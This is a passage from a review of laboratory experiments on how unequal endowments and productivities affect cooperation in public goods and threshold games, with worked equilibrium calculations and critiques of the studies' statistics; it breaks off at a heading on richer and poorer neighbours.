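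To find the best share, we compare the cost of raising s slightly, which is (1 − m) times the endowment, with the discomfort this removes, which is 2t × (q − s). The player raises her contribution until the two are equal, which gives

s = q − (1 − m) × endowment / (2t)

If the result is negative, she gives nothing. Suppose m = 0.5, t = 50, and half of the group is rich. Each player then falls short of the believed share by half a percentage point for every point of endowment.

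| Endowments (poor, rich) | Share others are believed to give | Share given by the poor | Share given by the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 and 30 | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 and 30 | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 and 36 | 52% | 50% | 34% |

In the second row, inequality has no effect on beliefs. The poor contribute a larger share of their money because each percentage point now costs them less, and the rich contribute a smaller share. The average contribution falls from 10 points to 9.5 because the rich have more of the money.

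In the last two rows, people expect others to give less as inequality grows. For the poor, this pessimism exactly offsets the lower cost of giving, so their share stays at 50 per cent. For the rich, both effects reduce the share they give. Suchon and Théroude think this combination best fits their main result, and they cite earlier experiments in which people expected less cooperation in unequal groups. If people instead expected others to give more, the poor would raise their share and the effect on the rich would be unclear.

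The model shows that a taste for matching others can produce the observed gap without any concern about unequal payoffs. It fits the first round less well. Beliefs move the shares of rich and poor up or down together, so the gap between them depends only on their endowments, m and t. Unless rich and poor players begin with different beliefs, the gap should therefore widen with inequality from the first decision, but the data show no sign of this widening.

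The model also implies that people in a group where everyone has 30 points give a smaller share than people in a group where everyone has 10. In the pooled regressions, however, an extra dollar of endowment lowers the share given by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The average endowment was worth about $6, so differences of a few dollars cannot explain a gap of 12 percentage points between rich and poor. This suggests that relative position matters more than the absolute cost of giving, although comparing the value of money across such different experiments is a rough test.

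### Matching points instead of shares

Following the economist Robert Sugden, Buckley and Croson propose that people feel obliged to give their fair share, which in a group of four might mean a quarter of the group's total contribution. Under this rule, a member with 50 tokens owes no more than a member with 25.

They tested this by comparing each person's contribution with the group's average and then looking at what the person gave in the next round. For each token someone had given below the average, she raised her next contribution by about 0.56 tokens relative to what she would otherwise have given. People who had given more than the average tended to cut back. However, a person who gives unusually little in one round will often give more in the next simply because her behaviour varies, so the estimate probably exaggerates how much people respond to others.

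If members try to match the number of points others give, that could explain why the pooled pattern appears only after the first round, since nobody has seen the others' contributions before then. As rich and poor members move towards the same number of points, the rich give a smaller share of their endowment than the poor, and the difference grows with the gap in endowments. Matching would also fit the calculation in which a rich member's contribution stays near 60 points. The pooled data don't support exact matching, since the rich still give more points than the poor, but a very poor member may not have enough points to match them.

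*Fairness and Accountability* (Visser, 2013) compared several models of social norms in South African fishing communities and found better support for matching shares, meaning that people expected one another to contribute in proportion to their endowments. The rule people apply may therefore vary from place to place, and group members who apply different rules can easily disagree about who is free-riding.

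### The range of results behind the average

The experiments in the pool do not all agree. *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on public good contributions* (Cherry, Kroll and Shogren, 2005) is among those that found harm. In that experiment, 124 people in 31 groups made one decision each, and groups with unequal endowments contributed less. The same researchers recall in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on contributions* (Kroll, Cherry and Shogren, 2007) that whether players had earned their endowments made no significant difference. They also point out that in a linear game, every player, rich or poor, does best for themselves by giving nothing and best for the group by giving everything.

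In *Inequality, institutions, and cooperation*, Markussen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment in the pool, with more than 1,300 people in villages across rural Vietnam. These participants also made a single decision. Inequality lowered total contributions because people with high endowments gave a significantly smaller share than people with low ones. A gap between rich and poor can evidently exist before anyone has seen what others do, even if its size does not depend on the degree of inequality at that stage. Inequality lowered contributions more where local corruption was worse, and corruption made people in unequal groups more pessimistic about what others would give. This supports the role of beliefs in Suchon and Théroude's model.

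Two South African experiments found no sign that inequality harmed cooperation. In one, by Hofmeyr, Burns and Visser, 80 secondary school students played in groups of four. In the unequal groups, two members had 30 tokens and two had 50. Inequality had no significant effect on contributions, and rich and poor students gave the same fraction of their endowments. But the inequality was small, with a Gini of 0.125. The pooled data would predict an effect of about 5 percentage points at that level, which a sample of 20 groups could have missed.

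The other took place in nine fishing communities where the allocation of fishing rights had been unequal and controversial. Visser and Burns, in *Bridging the Great Divide in South Africa* (2006), found that unequal groups contributed more than equal ones both with and without punishment, though the gain seems to have been clearest with punishment. Poor members gave a larger share than rich ones, and the difference grew once members could punish each other. Rich members received more punishment than poor ones, including when they gave a smaller share than the group average. The published version had more than 500 participants, so this experiment is harder to dismiss as too small. Suchon and Théroude suggest that South Africa's extreme inequality may explain both results, but they don't test this.

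*Individualism* (2025), a University of Zurich study too new to be in the pool, also found that unequal groups contributed more, at about 51 per cent of their endowments compared with 36 per cent in equal groups. The 120 participants, recruited online, played ten rounds in groups of four with m = 0.5. Members of equal groups had 100 tokens each. Some unequal groups had two members with 150 tokens and two with 50, and in others the four members had 160, 120, 80 and 40. Both kinds of unequal group had a Gini of 0.25.

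All three kinds of group began at about 35 per cent, so the difference developed during play. Unequal groups that narrowed the payoff gap in the first round cooperated more later. In the study's interpretation, this early narrowing was a signal that strengthened members' identification with their group. But payoffs become more equal when rich members contribute, so the finding may mean only that groups whose rich members cooperate early go on cooperating. The significance tests also treat the 120 people as independent, although they played in 30 groups that differed greatly from one another. A few unusually successful groups could have produced much of the gain.

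A broader meta-analysis by Yang and Konrath (2023) shows even more variation. It combines 192 results from 100 studies of prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, both in cooperation games and in other settings. On average, greater inequality goes with slightly less prosocial behaviour (r = −0.064), but results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere between −0.45 and 0.34.

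The two analyses found average effects in the same direction. Yang and Konrath give a better idea of how inequality relates to helpful behaviour across many settings, including ones where it was not randomly assigned. But they lacked data on individual decisions, so they could not examine, as Suchon and Théroude did, how rich and poor members of the same group responded to inequality.

### Income and generosity outside the laboratory

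The finding that the rich give a smaller share as inequality grows resembles a disputed 2015 claim by Côté, House and Willer that people with high incomes are less generous only where inequality is high. *Pro-Diversity Beliefs and the Diverse Person's Burden* describes their evidence, a representative survey in which 1,498 Americans reported their household income and could share ten raffle tickets with another respondent. People with higher incomes shared fewer tickets, but only in the more unequal states.

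Other differences between states could have explained the survey result, so Côté and colleagues also ran an online experiment. They told some participants that their state was highly unequal and gave others information suggesting that it was relatively equal. Richer participants were again less generous when inequality was presented as high. The experiment randomly assigned the information about inequality but not participants' incomes, so richer and poorer participants may still have differed in other ways.

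In 2019, Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff looked for the same pattern in reported donations and volunteering and in a variant of the trust game played for money. They found no evidence that inequality changed the relationship between income and generosity. Côté and Willer replied in 2020 that the replications gave mixed evidence for the pattern, while Schmukle and Egloff maintained that the new attempts gave no evidence for it.

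Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. Côté and colleagues had proposed that inequality makes the rich feel entitled, and therefore less generous. Von Hermanni and Tutić (2019, *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?*) used the European Social Survey and found that people of higher social class felt more entitled, but that this link was weaker in more unequal societies. Suss (2023, *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high*) measured inequality within American ZIP codes and British neighbourhoods instead of states or countries. The American data were charitable donations reported to the tax authorities, which are less open to exaggeration than survey answers. In both countries, people with higher incomes were more generous where local inequality was high.

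Inequality aside, recent evidence does not suggest that richer people are generally less helpful. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports that Wu, Balliet and colleagues found slightly more prosocial behaviour among people of higher social class. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they could not. The University of Birmingham's *Wealth is strong predictor of prosocial behaviour around the world, study suggests* describes a study of 76 countries in which wealthier people were more likely to donate and volunteer.

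Part of the contrast with the laboratory comes from the choice of measure. A rich person can be more likely to donate, and can donate more, without giving a larger share of her income. Buckley and Croson cite figures for the year 2000 in which American families with incomes under $125,000 gave an average of 2.34 per cent to charity, while those with incomes under $10,000 gave 2.25 per cent. Richer families in this range gave more dollars, but the share hardly changed. In the pooled experiments, too, the rich contributed more points than the poor but a smaller share of what they had.

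The pooled experiments cannot settle the dispute over income, because having a larger endowment for an hour is very different from being rich for years. They also support Côté and colleagues less than the resemblance suggests. Sharing raffle tickets is a single decision made without seeing what others have done, so its closest equivalent in a public goods game is the first round. In that round, greater inequality did not make the rich give any less relative to the poor.

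## Unequal endowments combined with unequal productivity

In the public goods experiments described so far, a point in the pot was worth the same whoever contributed it. Outside the laboratory, people also differ in how much their contributions achieve. For example, an hour's work by an experienced programmer may add more to a joint project than an hour's work by a beginner. To study such differences, experimenters assign each player a productivity and multiply her contribution by it before dividing the pot equally. In a pair, a player with a productivity of 1.6 has an m of 0.8, because each point she contributes becomes 1.6 points and each player receives half.

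Inequality is aligned if the more productive player has the larger endowment, and misaligned if the less productive player has it.

### When full contribution can last

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) works out when unequal players can sustain full contribution through direct reciprocity. Here w is again the probability of another round. The strongest threat players can make is to follow a strategy called Grim, in which they contribute everything until someone withholds money and nothing from then on. If Grim cannot sustain full contribution, no other strategy can.

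A player who stops contributing makes a saving in every round, starting immediately. From the next round on, she also loses what she had been receiving from the others' contributions. She therefore does better to keep contributing everything if

w × (benefit per round from the others' contributions) ≥ (saving per round from withholding her own)

Suppose one player has 36 tokens a round, the other has 12, and both have a productivity of 1.6. If the rich player withholds her 36 tokens, she gives up the 28.8 they would have returned to her, so she saves 7.2. She also risks losing the 9.6 she gets from her partner's 12 tokens, so she will keep contributing if w is at least 7.2/9.6, or 0.75. The poor player saves only 2.4 by withholding and risks losing the 28.8 he gets from the rich player's tokens, so he will contribute if w is at least about 0.08. He therefore has a strong incentive to contribute,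 but his threat to withhold 12 tokens gives the rich player a much weaker one.

The same calculation for five combinations of endowments and productivities gives the following minimum values of w.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Payoff to each player if both give everything | Lowest w that sustains this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 0.25 |
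| Endowment inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 0.75 |
| Productivity inequality | 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 38.4 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 42 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 34.8 | None |

When both players contribute everything, they earn the same amount because they split the pot evenly and neither keeps anything back. Under aligned inequality, where the rich player is also the more productive one, the pot is 36 × 1.9 + 12 × 1.3 = 84, or 42 each. The rich player could keep 36 by never contributing, so she earns 6 more tokens a round when both contribute fully. Under misaligned inequality, the pot is 36 × 1.3 + 12 × 1.9 = 69.6, or 34.8 each. She can keep 36 whatever her partner does, so no threat can make a self-interested rich player contribute everything.

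Reciprocity can still support partial contributions in the misaligned case. If the poor player gives all 12 tokens, the rich player is better off than with no cooperation if she gives no more than 32. The theory therefore rules out full contribution but doesn't explain why contributions should fall far below that.

Hauser and colleagues also prove that full contribution is impossible if one player holds nearly all of the endowment. They show that if players differ only in their endowments, full contribution is possible with equal endowments whenever it is possible with unequal ones. If productivities differ, full contribution may be possible only with unequal endowments. In the table, for instance, a w of 0.3 is enough for the aligned pair but not for the pair with the same productivities and equal endowments.

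### Experiments with linear returns

Hauser and colleagues tested these predictions with 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants played in fixed pairs, and 203 pairs finished. The productivities were those in the table, and the endowments were either equal (50 and 50) or again in a ratio of three to one (75 and 25). Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50 per cent chance of being the last.

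The surplus in the next table is the amount by which a pair's total payoff exceeded its total endowment, as a percentage of that endowment.

| Treatment | Share of total endowment contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Endowment inequality | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Productivity inequality | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 45.5% | 23.1% |

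The results fit the equilibrium condition well. From round 20 on, w was 0.5, which can sustain full contribution in the three treatments where people contributed over 70 per cent, but not in the two with low contributions. Other explanations also fit the low contributions under endowment inequality, since rich players give a smaller share in many public goods experiments where reciprocity between two people plays no part.

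Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus, but it didn't make people more cooperative than equal endowments did. Pairs with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 contributed about 73 per cent in both cases (p = 0.40). The surplus was larger because the more productive player had more of the money.

The less productive player lost little when the more productive player received the larger endowment. With equal endowments of 50, the more productive player earned 71.6 tokens a round and the less productive one 72.2. With endowments of 75 and 25, they earned 84.2 and 70.8. The less productive player's endowment halved, but his payoff fell by only 1.4 tokens because his partner put nearly three quarters of her larger endowment into their shared pot.

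Under misaligned inequality, where the poor player was more productive, the rich gave 39.7 per cent of their endowment and the poor gave 62.9 per cent. In 12.4 per cent of rounds both players gave 25 tokens, which was all of the poor player's endowment and a third of the rich player's. Hauser and colleagues also counted how often players gave at least the share of their endowment that their partner had given in the previous round. Poor players did so 86 per cent of the time and rich players only 45 per cent, so they mostly lacked a shared standard. Players did share one under aligned inequality, where the rich player was more productive and both matched or exceeded their partner's previous share more than 85 per cent of the time.

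Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated this experiment with students in Beijing as part of a much larger project with 16 treatments and almost 1,700 participants. The project varied endowments, productivities, group size and how contributions produced a reward. For the linear game in pairs, they recruited 550 students and used the endowments and productivities in the first table above. Each student played two games, one in each player's role, with a different partner each time.

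Contributions were again highest under full equality, productivity inequality and aligned inequality, at about 70 per cent of endowments. They were significantly lower under endowment inequality, and lowest under misaligned inequality, at about 55 per cent. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus and misaligned inequality the smallest.

Both players gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds under aligned inequality, 26.1 per cent under endowment inequality and 18.3 per cent under misaligned inequality. This order matches the rich player's incentive. When both players contribute everything, she earns 6 tokens more than by keeping her 36 tokens under aligned inequality, 2.4 more under endowment inequality and 1.2 less under misaligned inequality. Some rich students must therefore have accepted a small loss under misaligned inequality, where the theory rules out full contribution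 by self-interested players. They may have liked the equal payoffs or followed the rule that everyone gives everything.

In all three treatments with unequal endowments, rich players gave more tokens than their partners but a smaller share of their endowments, though the difference in shares was smallest under aligned inequality. Payoffs were more equal than endowments, most of all under aligned inequality. Based on average payoffs in the earlier online experiment, the Gini coefficient within a pair fell from 0.25 for endowments to about 0.04 for payoffs under aligned inequality, 0.11 under endowment inequality and 0.15 under misaligned inequality.

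The statistical tests treat each pair in each game as independent, although every student belonged to two pairs, so they somewhat overstate the certainty of the results. However, the treatments ranked almost identically in two very different settings, American-style online piecework and a university computer room in Beijing.

Another 312 students played the linear game in groups of four, with two players of each type. Wang and colleagues tested only full equality, aligned inequality and misaligned inequality in groups of this size. Aligned groups again had the largest surplus, but contributions were now similar in all three treatments. Misalignment therefore did not reduce cooperation in the larger groups as it had in pairs, and aligned groups did better because the money they contributed was more productive.

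### How players learn to cooperate

An equilibrium condition identifies outcomes that can last, but players still have to reach them. Hauser and colleagues simulated this process with a learning model that they named introspection dynamics. Two simulated players begin with some strategy each. At every step, the program picks one of them and draws an alternative strategy at random. It compares the payoff she has been getting with the payoff the alternative would have brought her against the same partner. She then switches with probability

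1 / (1 + exp(−s × gain))

where the gain is the alternative's payoff minus her current one, and s measures how strongly payoffs affect her choice. With s = 1, she adopts an alternative worth 2 points more 88 per cent of the time and one worth 2 points less 12 per cent of the time. If s is very large, she almost never accepts a loss.

In introspection dynamics, each player compares only strategies that are open to her. In many older models, players instead copy others who earn more. This makes little sense when players are unequal, because a player with 12 tokens can't imitate someone who contributes 30.

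The simulated players also make occasional mistakes, and under Grim a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Cooperation emerged instead through Win-Stay Lose-Shift. A player using this strategy contributes everything in the first round and after any round in which both players gave the same share, and otherwise contributes nothing. After a mistake, both players contribute nothing for one round and then contribute everything again.

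Win-Stay Lose-Shift deters cheating less, because a player who cheats loses only one round of cooperation. It can be an equilibrium only if w times the gain from a round of mutual contribution is at least as large as the saving from withholding. Under endowment inequality, the rich player with 36 tokens gains 2.4 from mutual contribution and saves 7.2 by withholding, so the condition fails for any w. Under aligned inequality, she gains 6 and saves 1.8, so a w of 0.3 is enough. The strategy can be stable in the three treatments where people contributed most, but not in the other two, where the simulations predicted low contributions.

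### How unequal endowments should be

These experiments tested only one unequal distribution, a ratio of three to one. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, calculated the most resilient and the most efficient distributions for groups of any size. The most resilient distribution sustains full contribution at the lowest possible w. The most efficient one produces the largest total payoff of all distributions for which full contribution is an equilibrium at a given w.

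For two players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, their formulas give these results.

| Share of the endowment held by the more productive player | Lowest w that sustains full contribution | Total payoff as a multiple of total endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 69% (most resilient) | 0.17 | 1.71 |
| 75% (used in the experiments) | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| 87% (most efficient if w = 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.82 |
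| 93% (most efficient as w approaches 1) | 1.00 | 1.86 |

Moving money from the less productive player to the more productive one makes cooperation more stable at first. With equal endowments, the less productive player is more tempted to withhold, because he gets back only 65 per cent of what he contributes. A smaller endowment reduces what he can save by withholding and increases what he loses if his partner withholds in response. Once the more productive player holds over 69 per cent of the total endowment, she becomes the harder one to deter, because her partner has too little left to withhold in response. Each token moved still raises the total payoff, until full contribution is no longer an equilibrium.

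The most stable distribution therefore need not maximise welfare, which Hübner and colleagues define as the sum of the players' payoffs. They prove that the most efficient distribution is always the more unequal of the two, except when productivities are equal or when w is so low that only one distribution works. This definition does not reflect how the players divide the total, although in this game they all receive equal payoffs at full contribution.

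With three players, the most resilient and most efficient distributions can diverge further. In an example with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the most resilient distribution gives the players about 51, 26 and 23 per cent of the endowment and yields a total payoff of 2.025 times the endowment. If w is 0.3, the most efficient distribution gives them about 59, 33 and 8 per cent and yields 2.174 times the endowment. Under some parameters, the most efficient distribution leaves the least productive player with nothing to contribute, which the most resilient distribution never does.

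The efficient distribution is fragile because it lies at the edge of the region where full contribution can last. When Hübner and colleagues simulated learning with introspection dynamics, the best results usually came from distributions between the efficient one and the most resilient one. For players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, total payoff peaked when the more productive player held about 79 per cent of the total endowment. The best distribution tended to be closer to the most resilient one when simulated players made many mistakes or responded weakly to payoffs.

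Larger groups need more equal endowments to keep cooperation stable. In a large group, even a productive member gets back only a small part of what she contributes, so everyone is about equally tempted to withhold and there is less reason to give them different endowments. Hübner and colleagues show that in the most resilient distribution for a group of n people, the largest endowment is at most (n − 1)/(n − highest productivity) times the smallest. In a group of ten whose most productive member has a productivity of 1.9, the largest endowment can therefore exceed the smallest by no more than about 11 per cent. The case for stabilising cooperation by giving productive people much larger endowments thus applies mainly to small groups, or to people who get back nearly as much as they contribute.

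### Why threshold games reverse the result

These results depend on a pot that grows with every contribution. In a threshold game, a group instead gets a fixed reward if its contributions reach a set level and nothing otherwise. A bridge is an example, because a half-built bridge is useless. Wang and colleagues also ran their five two-player treatments as threshold games, with 554 students. Each player received 20 tokens in any round in which the pair reached the threshold.

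Unequal endowments now reduced the surplus whether or not they matched productivities. Pairs reached the threshold significantly less often in the three treatments with unequal endowments (endowment inequality, aligned inequality and misaligned inequality) than in the two with equal endowments. The results were similar for 276 students in groups of four. Pairs had most of their difficulty in the first few rounds, while groups of four had difficulty throughout the game.

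When both players have a productivity of 1 and the threshold is 24, reaching it doesn't require anyone to act against her own interest. If one player gives 12 tokens, the other would save 12 by withholding her own contribution but lose 20. The difficulty is agreeing on who gives what. When both have 24 tokens, the obvious solution is 12 each, which is both an equal amount and an equal share of their endowments. When they have 36 and 12, giving equal amounts and giving equal shares require different contributions.

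| Contributions (rich, poor) | Rich player's payoff | Poor player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts: 12 and 12 | 36 − 12 + 20 = 44 | 12 − 12 + 20 = 20 |
| Equal shares: 18 and 6 | 36 − 18 + 20 = 38 | 12 − 6 + 20 = 26 |
| Nothing from either | 36 | 12 |
| Each follows the rule that suits her or him: 12 and 6 | 36 − 12 = 24 | 12 − 6 = 6 |

If both players follow the same rule, they reach the threshold and each is better off than if neither had contributed. But the rich player earns 6 tokens more under equal amounts, and the poor player earns 6 more under equal shares. If each follows the rule that earns them more, together they contribute only 18 tokens, miss the threshold and end up worse off than if they had given nothing.

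They also cannot settle the matter by aiming for equal payoffs. Equal payoffs would require the rich player to pay all 24 tokens, leaving both players with 32, but she could keep 36 by giving nothing. In the linear game, by contrast, full contribution is an obvious goal that also produces equal payoffs.

Reciprocity does not help much in the threshold game either. Wang and colleagues found that players in the linear game gave more after their partner had given more, but in the threshold game this relationship was weak or negative. If a partner gives more than their share, the best response is to give less, because tokens above the threshold are wasted.

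Three of these treatments come from an earlier paper, *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023), which reports the results in more detail.

| Treatment in the 2023 experiment | Rounds in which pairs reached the threshold |
|---|---|
| Full equality | 94.9% |
| Endowments of 32 and 16 | 76.5% |
| Endowments of 36 and 12 | 77.3% |
| One player twice as productive | 88.6% |
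| One player three times as productive | 94.2% |

Doubling one player's wealth relative to the other's did as much harm as tripling it. This suggests that whether the two rules conflict matters more than how much they conflict. Differences in productivity alone did little harm, because players with equal endowments could still follow both rules by giving 12 each.

When one player was three times as productive as her partner, she could have reached the threshold of 48 alone with 16 tokens. Most pairs instead settled on giving 12 each, which wasted tokens because it used 24 in total, but left both players with 32. If the productive player had contributed alone, she would have received 28 and her partner 44.

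After the experiment, participants stated which contributions they thought fairest. When endowments differed, equal shares was clearly the most common answer, yet only about a quarter of pairs with unequal endowments settled on it. When pairs failed, it was usually because the rich player or both players gave less than half of their endowment, and seldom because only the poor player did. This counts against explaining the failures purely as innocent misunderstandings about fairness. Some rich players may have recognised equal shares as the fair rule and still hoped to pay less. But participants answered after playing both roles, so they may have held different opinions while they were rich.

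The thresholds in the 2026 experiment also limit what can be concluded from the reversal. Wang and colleagues set each threshold at half of what the pair could produce by giving everything. With productivities of 3 and 1, the threshold was 48 when endowments were equal, 60 when inequality was aligned and 36 when it was misaligned. Aligned pairs therefore had to produce the most for the same reward. If their threshold had also been 48, they could have reached it by each giving 40 per cent of their endowment, or about 19 tokens in total instead of 24. The experiment shows that unequal endowments make coordination harder, but not that a group with a fixed target gains nothing from giving more resources to its most productive members.

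In aligned pairs, the rich player was productive enough to reach a threshold of 60 alone by giving 20 tokens, which left her with 36 and her partner with 32. A substantial proportion of pairs did this, and aligned inequality was the only unequal treatment in which the rich gave the larger share. Giving half each was still the most common outcome, although it took 4 more tokens in total.

### A preference for equal shares

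To find out what motives could produce all these patterns, Wang and colleagues added fairness to introspection dynamics. Their simulated players respond to what their partner gave in the previous round, and each player's satisfaction with a round is

payoff − A × (difference between the amounts given ÷ larger endowment) − B × (difference between the shares given)

The weights A and B (β and γ in the original) measure how much a player dislikes unequal amounts and unequal shares, respectively. Suchon and Théroude's model of public goods games includes a similar preference for matching shares. Wang and colleagues ran the simulation with many values of A and B to find those that best reproduced the average surplus in the five treatments.

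For the linear game, the best values were A = 0 and B = 14, which implies that people cared about giving equal shares of their tokens, not equal amounts. Suppose a player with 12 tokens gives all of them. If his partner, who has 36, holds back one token, their shares differ by 1/36, which lowers her satisfaction by 14/36, or about 0.39 points. She gains 0.05 points by holding back the token under aligned inequality, 0.2 under endowment inequality and 0.35 under misaligned inequality. The wish to match shares therefore outweighs the gain easily under aligned inequality but only barely under misaligned inequality. Contributions followed the same order, from highest under aligned inequality to lowest under misaligned inequality.

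Reciprocity is still necessary alongside this preference. When Wang and colleagues removed the players' ability to respond to each other, the model could no longer reproduce the high contributions in the linear game.

The estimates for the threshold game are much less informative, because many combinations of weights fitted about equally well. All of them gave some weight to both amounts and shares. The best fit was A = 18 and B = 94. Taken literally, these weights imply that a rich and a poor player who both gave 12 tokens would each lose 63 points of satisfaction over their unequal shares, more than either could earn in the round. But a substantial number of pairs did give equal amounts, so the weights suggest that both rules matter, but probably don't measure how much.

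The general fit is also a fairly weak test of the model, because the researchers adjusted three numbers (A, B and s) to match five averages. Using the same two weights for both games gave a worse fit and overestimated how often pairs with unequal endowments would reach the threshold. People may apply different standards of fairness in different games, or the model may leave out something that makes coordination difficult.

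### Rich and poor players facing a climate threshold

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier threshold experiment that used climate negotiations as its setting, where disagreement over who should pay is common. In Magdeburg, 240 students played in groups of six. Each had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. Members kept whatever they had left if their group paid in at least €120; otherwise they had a 50 per cent chance of losing it all.

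The computer made the first three decisions for everyone. In the equal groups, it paid in €2 a round for each member. In the unequal groups, it paid in €4 a round for three members and nothing for the other three, so the first three began round 4 with €28 each and the others with €40. All groups had €36 in the account by then. The poorer players had less because they had already paid in more. They resemble countries that have contributed less than others to past emissions and to the wealth that came with them.

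To reach the target, the six players had to contribute another €84 over the last seven rounds. The following examples show how the division of this amount affects what each player ends up with.

| Further payment by each rich player | Further payment by each poor player | Rich player ends with | Poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €20 on average | €14 on average |
| €14 | €14 | €26 | €14 |
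| €16 | €12 | €24 | €16 |
| €20 | €8 | €20 | €20 |

If everyone pays the same from round 4 on, the rich gain €6 compared with taking the gamble, while the poor gain nothing on average. If the rich pay €20, rich and poor players each end with €20, but the rich gain nothing on average compared with gambling. Only a split between these two makes everyone better off than gambling.

Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal groups. In another 20 groups, players could make non-binding pledges about how much they intended to give, after round 3 and again after round 7. Seven of these ten equal groups and six of the ten unequal groups reached the target.

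With ten groups per condition, the effect of inequality is quite uncertain. If inequality made no difference, a gap at least as large as five successes to two would arise in the predicted direction about 17 per cent of the time. The evidence that pledges helped unequal groups is somewhat stronger (p = 0.085 in a one-sided test). A benefit from pledges also makes sense if the main obstacle is agreeing on a division, since players can compare their intentions before they risk any money. The participants in Beijing could not communicate, so their experiment can't show whether pledges would have solved the same problem there.

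In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor members each paid about €20 over the whole game, so the rich made up for the payments the computer had taken from the poor. In the groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Since €12 of the poor players' total was compulsory, the rich voluntarily gave about twice as much as the poor, but still paid less overall.

The rich also gave more from the start in groups that succeeded (€3.17 in round 4) than in groups that failed (€2.06). Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early signals from the rich were decisive. However, the link is partly arithmetic, because every euro the rich pay counts towards the target. To measure how much a generous first payment from the rich encouraged others, an experiment would have to assign such payments to some groups at random.

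After the game, 90 per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more than the poor in the last seven rounds. Among the rich, 75 per cent agreed in the groups that succeeded and 53 per cent in those that failed. Some rich players may by then have adopted a view that excused what they had done. Either way, players' opinions about fairness depended heavily on the position the computer had assigned them an hour earlier.

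## Cooperation when people can see one another's wealth

In most public goods experiments with unequal endowments, players know how much the others have, whereas people outside the laboratory often don't know what their neighbours or colleagues earn. Two research teams, both including the psychologist David Rand, tested the effect of this knowledge by showing players one another's wealth in some groups and hiding it in others. Visible wealth reduced cooperation and helped inequality to last in one team's experiment, but raised contributions and reduced inequality in the other's.

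### Networks with visible or hidden wealth

For *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), Nishi, Shirado and colleagues recruited 1,462 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into 80 groups of about 17. The computer linked 30 per cent of the possible pairs in each group at random, so each player began with about five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player either cooperated with all her neighbours, paying 50 units per neighbour to give each of them 100, or paid nothing. This is a donation game with several recipients, where c is 50 and b is 100. With five neighbours, cooperating cost 250 units, half the average starting wealth.

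After each round, players learned what their neighbours had done, and the computer picked 30 per cent of all pairs in the group at random. In each of these pairs, one player could end an existing tie, or the two could form a new one if both agreed. Players could therefore drop neighbours who had not cooperated. They added their earnings to their wealth, which was worth a dollar per 1,000 units at the end.

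In the equal groups, everyone started with 500 units. In groups with low inequality (a Gini of about 0.2), either half the players had 700 and half had 300, or 30 per cent had 850 and the rest had 350. In groups with high inequality (about 0.4), 30 per cent had 1,150 and the rest had 200. Players in half of the groups could see their neighbours' current wealth as well as their own, while the others saw only their own.

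### Less cooperation and more lasting inequality

Visible wealth lowered the cooperation rate by 21 percentage points (p < 0.001), from about 72 to 51 per cent. Players also had one fewer neighbour on average, and their average wealth over the ten rounds was about 490 units, or nearly a quarter, lower.

Some of this difference was already there in round 1, before players had seen how the others behaved. About 72 per cent cooperated when wealth was hidden and 65 per cent when it was visible (p = 0.01), according to the regressions in the paper's supplementary information. The difference then grew, perhaps because players were more likely to cooperate after most of their neighbours had done so. Visibility did not directly affect which ties players made or broke. They preferred neighbours who had cooperated, and there were fewer of those when wealth was visible.

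The effect on inequality depended on how unequal the group was at the start.

| Starting inequality | Average Gini, wealth hidden | Average Gini, wealth visible | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.45 |
| Low | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| High | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

Nishi and colleagues describe the 0.104 as the difference in the final round, but it comes from a regression covering all ten rounds, so it is better read as the average difference over the game. In the groups with high starting inequality, the Gini coefficient fell from about 0.4 in both conditions, but it fell much further when wealth was hidden. The groups with low starting inequality began at about 0.19. Their Gini averaged the same over the game when wealth was hidden, but rose to an average of about 0.23 when it was visible.

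The Gini coefficient measures gaps relative to average wealth, so it rises when gaps widen and also when average wealth falls but the gaps stay the same. In the regressions, groups with high starting inequality had an estimated average gap of 674 units when wealth was hidden and 847 when it was visible, and average wealth of about 1,960 and 1,530, respectively. If the gap had stayed at 674, the lower wealth alone would have produced nearly half of the increase in the Gini. In the groups that started equal, visibility narrowed the average gap by about 125 units, but the Gini did not fall, because average wealth was also lower.

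### How richer and poorer neighbours behaved

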